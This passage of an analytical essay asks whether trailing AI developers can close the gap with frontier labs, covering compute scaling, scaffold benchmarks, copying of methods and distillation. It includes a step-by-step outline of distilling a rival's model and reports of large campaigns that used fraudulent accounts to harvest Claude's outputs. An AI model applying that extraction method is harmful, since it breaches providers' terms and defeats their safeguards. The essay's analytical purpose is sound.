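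Mertens and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a model from 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other term by *b* converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. By this measure, progress shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024.

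Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but their breakdown of the change over time is easier to interpret. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7 and the difference between the two companies +0.3, while the remainder was −1.3. Compute's contribution exceeds the total rise because GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for a model of its size.

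One reason for the shortfall could be an overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute. Mertens and colleagues took the figure from a website that estimates compute for closed models, and it is about 60 times Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5. If the true figure were a tenth of that estimate, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the website's estimates, and compute remained the largest factor.

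Another weakness is that *b* may be smaller for large models. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation to the 61 largest models from major developers, *b* was 0.47 instead of 0.79. At that value, the nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 points, and shared progress would explain about 0.8. Shared progress would then be equivalent to roughly 50 times more compute, instead of 7.5 times. These estimates rest on few models and have wide margins of error, but they suggest that the frontier depends less on compute than the headline result implies.

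Efficiency gains are largest below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could score at least 15% after the correction for guessing. Among major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold, from about 10^23.1 operations for a Google model to 10^21.4 for an Nvidia model. When they included smaller developers, it fell close to 8,000-fold. That figure calls for caution because it depends on whichever model passed a low mark with the least compute, and one model tuned to the test could produce it. The estimates also leave out the compute used by any larger model that served as a teacher. Both of Pilz and colleagues' effects are still visible in the data, as a modest score came to require far less compute while the best score rose from 30% to 85%.

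The developer terms do not show that frontier companies have the best methods. Microsoft's models perform as well as a small developer's would with about 60 times more compute, while DeepSeek's advantage is only 2.3-fold. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are around tenfold, but they are too uncertain to rule out no advantage. Mertens and colleagues conclude that proprietary methods matter less for staying ahead at the frontier than for making small, efficient models. For a trailing developer, this would mean that good methods can produce a model near last year's level with relatively little compute, but matching the current leader takes about as much compute as the leader used.

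### Anthropic's emphasis on algorithms

Kaplan (2026) gives algorithms more credit than Mertens and colleagues do, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. As Anthropic's chief science officer, he can see the company's real compute figures, which Mertens and colleagues could not. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

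On the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) took this as bad news for plans to control the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less compute than people thought, more developers can train one. The figure of 10^26 is only about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, pointed out that "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. Nesov guesses that the first Fable model took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods developed since then would reduce this to 10^26. If both guesses are right, a developer would need Anthropic's newest methods and 17 times the compute of Kimi K2.5 to match the first Fable model, which Anthropic has already improved on.

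A lower compute figure also doesn't shrink the observed gap in capability. If Anthropic used less compute than outsiders thought, more of its lead must come from better methods. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes a similar conclusion from Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, who says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it cannot see their figures.

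Trailing developers can learn a leader's methods in ways that would not get them its data centres. Departing employees can take ideas with them, and rivals can sometimes work ideas out from a finished product. However, a trailing developer can rent more chips, whereas it cannot buy a method it does not know.

### Reconciling the two accounts

Growth and the gap between developers can have different causes, which resolves most of the conflict. Suppose a leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, twofold from more compute and fivefold from better algorithms. Algorithms then dominate its progress, as Kaplan says. But if every rival has the same algorithms, the gap between developers at any given time comes entirely from compute. Kaplan's statement would support the case for catch-up only if trailing developers improved their algorithms faster than Anthropic does.

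The two accounts also cover different kinds of model. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. When they added these models back, progress at the frontier appeared less dependent on scale, though compute was still the largest factor. Their data end with GPT-4.5, just as developers were shifting effort from larger pre-training runs to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, according to Radar Digital, but scores 137 on Anthropic's index to o3's 149. The comparison is imperfect because the testing conditions differed, but it suggests that the relationship Mertens and colleagues measured up to early 2025 may overstate the role of training compute since then.

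"Algorithmic progress" is hard to separate from growth in compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026), by the first author of the 2023 review of enhancements, illustrates this with invented numbers. In its example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 the next. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so it reports that its algorithms improved about threefold. Testing the new methods at the old scale might have shown only a 2.5-fold gain, because the rest depends on the added compute. Davidson guesses that companies usually measure progress at the new scale, which would make a statement like Kaplan's partly a statement about compute.

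Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This fits Tadepalli's model, in which a company turns research compute into better methods. The training run for a Claude model could then be fairly small even if the experiments behind it were very expensive. A trailing developer that learned the results of those experiments could skip much of that expense, but one that had to rediscover them would need a large research budget of its own. MiniMax and Zhipu AI seem closer to the second case, since Epoch AI finds that both still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

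## Whether enhancements help strong base models more than weak ones

A trailing developer that adopts a technique applies it to a weaker base model. Even when everyone uses the technique, the gap narrows if it helps weak models more than strong ones, and widens if it helps strong models more. Davidson and colleagues estimated a single compute-equivalent gain for most techniques and left open how that gain changes with the scale of the base model.

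Suppose the gain is proportional to *C*^*a*, where *C* is the base model's effective compute before the enhancement. The leader starts with *R* times as much, so its gain is *R*^*a* times the trailing developer's, and the ratio between them becomes

new *R* = *R*^(1 + *a*)

If *a* is zero, a ratio of ten stays at ten and the lag in the hypothetical case stays at 12 months. If *a* is 0.3, the ratio rises to 20 and the lag to 15.6 months. If *a* is −0.3, the ratio falls to five and the lag to 8.4 months. The lead would disappear completely if *a* were −1, meaning a developer with a tenth of the compute got ten times the gain.

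### How a score ceiling distorts the comparison

Researchers usually report gains in percentage points, which can make equal improvements look unequal. In the hypothetical tests below, an enhancement multiplies the effective compute of two models by the same factor. The effect is easiest to follow in *odds*, the number of tasks a model gets right for each one it gets wrong. On each test, the stronger model starts with four times the weaker model's odds, and the enhancement multiplies both models' odds by four.

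| Test | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test, before | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Easy test, after | 80% | 94% | 14 points |
| Hard test, before | 6% | 20% | 14 points |
| Hard test, after | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

On the easy test, the weaker model gains 30 points and the stronger one only 14, because the stronger one has little room left below 100%. The gap in points therefore seems to halve on the easy test, while the same enhancement seems to double it on the hard test. Yet the stronger model's odds of success are four times the weaker model's on both tests, with and without the enhancement.

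*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses scores on the log-odds scale partly for this reason. Converting scores to odds only partly solves the problem, because a test with impossible tasks has a real ceiling below 100%, and a gain from a score of zero cannot be expressed as a multiple of the starting odds. But if a weak model gains more than a strong one in odds as well as in points, a ceiling at 100% cannot fully explain the difference.

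### Early enhancements that needed large models

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion weights or more. It raised the score of the largest PaLM model, which has 540 billion weights, from about 18% to 57% on a set of school mathematics problems. Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and tended to do worse than when they answered directly. A year later, Toolformer tested tool use on a family of smaller models and found that the benefit appeared at around 775 million weights. Below that size, most tools made little difference.

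The two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 100, so no single size separates the models that can use enhancements from those that cannot. Training can also lower a threshold. In January 2025, DeepSeek released models with as few as 1.5 billion weights that it had taught to reason at length by fine-tuning them on R1's outputs. Wei and colleagues found their limit in models without this kind of training.

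A threshold holds a trailing developer back only until its models pass it. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 with 671 billion weights, was far above both thresholds. If the gain from a technique kept growing with compute, the disadvantage would last longer, because the trailing developer would always gain less than the leader.

### Training methods that work better at larger scale

Researchers have studied this kind of growth mainly in pre-training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides new training methods into two groups. A *compute-independent* method gives similar gains at low and high compute, while a *compute-dependent* method gives large gains at high compute but helps little, or even does harm, at low compute.

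From published results, they estimated that the largest gains came from compute-dependent methods. They credit the Transformer with a gain of 20 to 50 times, and mixture of experts, a design in which only a few parts of the network process each word, with 7 to 11 times. Among compute-independent methods, layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, a way of encoding word order, were each worth about 1.7 times. In the essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, guesses that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

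Their own experiment gives a less clear result. They trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million weights for 50,000 steps each, and added one method at a time. They measured each method's gain as the number of steps the plain model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model needed.

| Method | Group | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
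|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two methods reduce the computation a model needs to relate each word to the words before it. They did less harm in the larger model but still did not help. The methods in the other group lost much of their value as the model roughly doubled in size, so at these scales the useful methods helped the smaller model more. One entry also looks wrong, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the plain model at the larger size, which should have given it a gain above one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that big developers benefit most, and that claim rests on the published results.

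*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has stronger experimental evidence, because Gundlach and colleagues trained series of models at different sizes. They trained LSTMs, an older design, with up to 20.5 million weights, modern Transformers with up to 29 million, and "retro" Transformers without several improvements made after 2017. The modern and retro Transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate. The LSTMs fell further behind, needing 7.9 times the modern Transformers' compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times to reach a better one.

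Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the size of a large training run in 2023. They estimate that progress since the LSTM was worth a factor of about 3,360 at that scale. The switch to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and amount of data 3.7, and the other improvements 2.6. At 10^16 operations, the total could be only about 20. They conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with more compute more than they have helped smaller ones.

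Between those two scales, the total gain grows with compute about as fast as in Forethought's figures for the Transformer alone. Most of the gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, which every serious developer made years ago. The extrapolation from such small models is also very long, although the Transformer and the better balance still account for most of the progress when Gundlach and colleagues raise or lower the measured difference in scaling rates by 25%.

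*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case of this pattern, in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as a developer has the training compute to use them. A trailing developer would then stop benefiting first, and could gain nothing from a method that still helped the leader.

Trailing developers can still be large enough to benefit from methods that depend on scale. DeepSeek trained V3 with 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. Josephson notes that the most important methods in V3, including mixture of experts, work best at scale. DeepSeek had enough compute to use them, though far less than Meta.

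None of these experiments covers enhancements applied after pre-training. Josephson says that fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and techniques used while a model is answering probably scale differently, and Gundlach and colleagues also exclude scaffolds. Scaffolds are easier to test directly, because a researcher can put the same software around several finished models.

### Scaffolds that help weaker models more

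*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the clearest recent cases of a scaffold narrowing a gap. It tests models on four tasks that involve combining facts scattered through a long text, such as finding the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict the rest. It runs each model directly and then in four scaffolds, which let the model search the text and work through it in pieces.

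OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 60% directly and 68% with its best scaffold. GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, rose from 9.5% to 42.5%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B rose from zero to 38.5%. Both Chinese models overtook Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rose from 10% to 25%. OpenAI's model stayed first, but its lead over GLM-5.3 fell from 50.5 points to 25.5.

A ceiling effect cannot explain this result, because the best scaffold multiplied GLM-5.3's odds of success by seven and GPT-5.6-sol's by only 1.4. More likely, the scaffold helped GLM-5.3 keep track of a very long text, which GPT-5.6-sol could largely do already. Not every trailing model benefited, however. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 did not exceed 1.5% in any configuration.

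Scaffolds for repairing software show a similar pattern. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares public results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real reported faults in existing programs. With a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% and the newer Claude 4 Sonnet 64.9%. With a more elaborate one, OpenHands, they scored 66.4% and 70.4%, so the gap fell from 12 points to four. Switching from mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands multiplied the older model's odds of success by 1.8 and the newer model's by 1.3, so the weaker model gained more in both percentage points and odds.

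Hu and colleagues then ran ten Chinese open-weight models on 300 tasks from a harder version, SWE-bench Pro. They tested each model in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full coding product. OpenCode's advantage shrank from about six points for Qwen3-Max to 2.67 for the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. That is a drop from 18 tasks to eight, so chance could easily explain some of it. Among DeepSeek's models, OpenCode helped R1 a little, V3 and V3.1 more, and the strongest, V4-Pro, very little. V4-Pro scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent.

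### Scaffolds that help stronger models more

The pattern reversed when Hu and colleagues gave the same models more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, a model has to write a program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. Only the newest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode than in the minimal scaffold. On the full set of 200 programs, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1% to 52.5%. On GitTaskBench, where models have to work out how to use existing code for a new purpose, the benefit again appeared only partway up each model family, at Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1.

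Hu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Fixing a bug follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes only a few files, so a capable model can manage with simple tools. Developers may also have trained their models specifically for bug-fixing tests. Writing a large program requires far more planning and checking, and a complex scaffold can help with these only if the model is good enough to use it.

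These results are encouraging for the best-equipped trailing developers, whose newest models benefited most on the hard tasks. But Hu and colleagues tested no closed frontier models, so their results cannot show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would have gained more.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested frontier models on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Before running the experiment, Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. The table gives the percentage of the harder, Level 2 questions that each of five models answered correctly with each of three scaffolds. The first scaffold lets the model act and observe in a simple loop. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress. The third has the model write a full plan and then carry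 it out.

| Model | Simple loop | Planner, actor, rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most. The planner, actor and rater raised Haiku's score by 19 points and Opus's by 28, multiplying Haiku's odds of success by 2.2 and Opus's by 4.1. The gap between the two models grew from 24 points to 33. Under the third scaffold, the gap reached 58 points because Haiku did worse than in the simple loop.

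The top model also changed with the scaffold. GPT-5.5 led in the simple loop, Opus in the second scaffold and Gemini in the third. The second scaffold clearly helped Haiku, Sonnet and Opus but made little difference to GPT-5.5 and Gemini, so Starace attributes its benefit more to model family than to capability.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The simple loop had a web browser while the other scaffolds had a search tool, so its lower scores may be partly due to the different tools. The table also leaves out attempts that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. If those attempts count as failures, the second scaffold widens the gap between Haiku and Opus by only about three points. The second and third scaffolds had the same tools, so comparing them avoids the first problem. Replacing one with the other halved Haiku's score and barely affected Opus's.

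Developers do not have to use the same scaffold, however. If each model uses the one that suits it best, the gap between the top model and Haiku shrinks from 45 points to 35. The ratio of their odds of success falls only from 7.1 to 6.0, so most of the apparent narrowing comes from the ceiling on scores.

On the easier Level 1 questions, scaffolds changed Haiku's score by up to 25 points and Opus's by only three, which fits Starace's prediction. But most of Haiku's range came from a scaffold that cut its score to 23%, and its best scaffold beat the simple loop by only two points, so the wider range does not mean that Haiku benefited more. Opus already scored above 80%, which left it less room to improve.

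### Models too weak to use the help

A weak model has the most room to improve, but it may be unable to use a scaffold's help. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied scaffolds that improve with experience. After a batch of tasks, one model reads the record and writes instructions, called skills, for the next batch. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the score of the mid-range Qwen3-235B by 19.3 points. The weaker Qwen3-32B gained only 4.4 points, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6.

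Lin and colleagues attribute the strongest models' small gain to a ceiling effect and the weakest models' small gain to two failures. Qwen3-32B opened the relevant skill only about 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. When it did open a skill, it drifted from the instructions much faster than the strong models did as the task went on.

Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model in the study, wrote skills that helped other models about as much as those written by Opus 4.6. A trailing developer may therefore not need a frontier model to build a good scaffold, but it does need a capable base model to use with it. With its best set of skills, the weakest of three test models still scored 18.6 to 35.2 points below the strongest model with its worst set, depending on the benchmark.

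The problem is clearer in scaffolds that rely more on the model's own judgment. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a model reviews each of its own proposed steps before carrying it out. Compared with a scaffold whose rules are fixed in code, this raised scores by one point for GPT-5.6 Sol and four for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but lowered them by one point for the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 12 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest model tested. The Qwen model replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good.

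*It's Not the Capability* (2026) also found no steady trend across 432 runs. The size of the scaffold's effect depended on how the developer had trained the model, including whether it was a chat or reasoning model, and on the model's general ability.

### Whether scaffolds preserve the order of models

If an enhancement improved every model by the same multiple, the order of the models would stay the same. Hardy and colleagues tested how often the order stays the same across scaffolds, using about 30,000 attempts by 54 models on nine benchmarks. Their measure is close to one when different scaffolds rank the models alike and close to zero when the rankings have little in common. It ranged from 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where models reproduce the results of scientific papers, to 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, where they carry out tasks on websites.

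This is evidence against a single multiplier for all models, but it does not show whether strong or weak models benefit more. Rankings change easily when models have similar scores. Most of the benchmarks also had only two scaffolds, and the plausible range for the lowest value runs from almost zero to 0.58. Starace cites a larger comparison by Ndzomga, with 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which the ranking of models stayed stable even though their scores changed.

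Other studies offer only weak evidence of equal gains for strong and weak models. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) treats each SWE-bench score as the sum of a contribution from the model and one from the scaffold. This accounts for almost 99% of the variation, as it would if a scaffold added the same number of points to every model. But the analysis fits 16 adjustable numbers to only 20 results, so a close fit is nearly guaranteed.

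*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares five scaffolds on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights and finds no clear trend with model size in how much the choice of scaffold matters. These models are all far smaller than trailing developers' best models.

Small samples can also lead to dramatic claims that enhancements widen the gap. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one scaffold tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 on a customer-service test. Each model was tested on only 15 tasks, and the gap grew from one task to three.

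Two other results, like Toolformer's win over GPT-3, come from enhancing only the smaller model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini with an automatically built scaffold outscored GPT-5.4 without one on all four benchmarks. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B in an optimised scaffold beat a 32-billion-weight model in a basic one on questions that require several facts. It also warns that a scaffold can raise an agent's average score while making it less able to solve harder problems.

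### Training a model to fit its scaffold

A developer that controls the base model can train it to work in a particular scaffold. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, before any extra training, more informative scaffolds helped GPT-5 Mini more than they helped two smaller open-weight models. On one hard type of task, the most informative scaffold raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 17% to 61%, while the open-weight models stayed at zero in most configurations. But after reinforcement learning inside that scaffold, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights scored 14.1 points higher than a 7-billion-weight version trained in a less informative one. A trailing developer can use this method too, although the study did not train a frontier model in the same way.

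Frontier companies may have an advantage because they build both the model and the scaffold. *AgencyBench* (2026) tested several models in Anthropic's agent software and in a general-purpose scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 20.5% in Anthropic's software, compared with 10.6% for the Chinese model GLM-4.6 and 8.6% for MiniMax-M2, though the comparison covers only ten scenarios. The gains for the Chinese models suggest that their developers may also have trained them to work in Anthropic's software.

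The advantage of a specialised scaffold may disappear on longer and more varied tasks. METR (2026) compared its own general scaffolds, which any developer could write, with Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex for GPT-5. It measured the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Neither product made a statistically significant difference. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples, and Codex did so in only 14.5%. METR's tasks run without a human user, but people normally use both products interactively, so the products may still help in ordinary work.

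## What trailing developers gain from copying methods and training on rivals' outputs

A trailing developer can copy methods the leader has already worked out and train on the outputs of the leader's models. Cheap enhancements narrow the gap only if they help trailing developers much more than leaders, and these two shortcuts are the most likely to do so because both depend on another developer being ahead.

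### How methods spread between companies

Methods spread as researchers talk to each other, change employers and reconstruct each other's work from public hints. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that a secret about training a model may take only a sentence or two to write down, and that people who change jobs often take such secrets with them. Others are stolen, as in 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. Even learning that something works helps rivals, because they will put more effort into finding a solution they know exists.

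Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives two examples of fast copying. The first is the copying of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind at first disclosed only an outline of the design. Working from that outline, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. The team published it in July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind published its full method. On one measure of structural accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute, though Ho guesses that AlphaFold 2 was more efficient overall.

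Reasoning models are the other example. DeepSeek and several other developers released their own within months of OpenAI's o1-preview. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If this hearsay is true, reproducing a method takes much less time than getting its full benefit, since the speed-up that nostalgebraist attributes to reasoning training appears in Anthropic's models only in late 2025.

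### Why copying does not close a compute gap

Copying can remove only the part of a leader's advantage that comes from methods. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute and uses methods that are six months old, in a field where methods improve fivefold a year. The old methods widen the gap by a further factor of 2.2, so *R* is about 22. If the follower could copy every new method the day it was invented, *R* would fall only to ten.

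The follower could do better if copying let it skip experiments. If it spends 80% of its compute on experiments and 20% on training the models it releases, halving the experiments would free enough compute to triple the training run and cut *R* from ten to about 3.3. MiniMax and Zhipu AI do not seem to have managed this, since both still spend more on experiments than on final training runs.

Copying also takes time, because the follower has to work out the missing details and may need a new pre-training run. Economists have found that one firm's research benefits others, but Ho doubts that the effect is large enough to offset a tenfold shortage of compute. In one estimate, a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor stand-in for AI capability, but the estimate gives no reason to think the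 effect is that large.

Leading developers also copy from trailing ones. Researchers move in both directions between small laboratories and rich companies, and frontier companies read the academic literature. Chinese developers often publish their methods along with their weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of their methods secret, so copying from published work is easier for leaders than for followers.

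### How distillation works

Distillation has a strict meaning and a looser one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every token it might write. In the strict version, which Google researchers introduced in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities. Training minimises

−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*)

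where *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for token *w*, *q*(*w*) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. In the looser version, which is what most people now mean by the word according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, the student sees only the text that the teacher produced. Training then minimises −log *q*(*w*) for the one token that the teacher actually chose.

With enough text, training a student model on the tokens another model chooses pushes it in the same direction as training on that model's full list of probabilities for each token, but a single chosen token contains far less information than the full list. Companies that sell access to their models do not normally reveal the full list, so outsiders have to train on the chosen tokens, while the model's owner can use either.

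A trailing developer that distils a rival's model typically works through these steps:

1. It assembles prompts, such as science questions, programming tasks or longer jobs that require tools.
2. It sends them to the teacher and records the responses. The most useful records include the reasoning that the teacher wrote before its answer and every use it made of a tool. Frontier companies hide or summarise this reasoning, partly to make distillation harder.
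3. It throws out bad records, for example programs that fail their tests.
4. It fine-tunes its own base model to predict the recorded text.
5. It continues with reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts at tasks.

The teacher can help in other ways as well, by writing practice tasks, cleaning up existing data or grading the student's answers.

The fine-tuning itself takes very little compute. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. One pass through that data with a 32-billion-weight model takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 itself took roughly 5,000 times as many.

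### What the student learns

The first attempts to imitate ChatGPT were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters often judged the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, programming and reasoning, the models closed little of the gap, except on tasks that the training data covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a developer would gain more from a better base model than from imitation.

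The models trained on R1's outputs did much better, probably because they learned from long worked solutions rather than just finished answers. DeepSeek started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table gives percentage scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students; MATH, a broader set of mathematics problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

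| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

On MATH, even the 7-billion-parameter student stayed within five points of its teacher. On GPQA it fell 22 points behind, and the smallest student scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Science questions require much knowledge as well as reasoning, and a small model can store less of it. Zhang and colleagues' data on post-training show the same difference between mathematics and knowledge.

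Ho compared these students with models that had no such teacher. With distillation, models needed several times less pre-training compute on GPQA and at least a hundred times less on MATH. The reduction on MATH would easily make up for a tenfold gap. But the two results differ too much for either to be a safe guide to general ability, so Ho looked for evidence from wider sets of tests.

Olmo 3, an open model trained partly through distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which for models of equal size means about a sixth of the training compute. Other parts of the Olmo 3 recipe also contributed, so sixfold is an upper limit on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about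 56% of the time in blind comparisons. The mini models often do worse, however, on questions that depend on recalling facts.

Ho guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less, so it would narrow a tenfold compute gap without closing it. Ho calls the evidence patchy, and the estimate excludes what the follower pays for access to the teacher model. Of the shortcuts Ho considers, distillation comes closest to giving followers an advantage that leaders don't have.

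### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

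MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted examples of Claude writing code and using tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade responses against a marking scheme, with the grades to be used as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, so a trailing developer can start collecting a new model's outputs almost immediately.

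None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. China's commerce ministry responded to similar accusations from the US government in September. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

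The later campaigns were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes activity by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below assume that the campaigns lasted throughout each period.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
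| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total is about nine times the February figure for all three companies combined. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train three generations of Qwen models. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept answers for training.

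The evidence for some other claims is weaker. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Kratsios did not explain how the government knew, according to the news site CyberScoop. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled K3 from OpenAI's models, but in September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. In the one ten-day sample of Moonshot's traffic that Anthropic describes in detail, most requests went to Anthropic's Opus models, not to Fable.

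### How much the data helps

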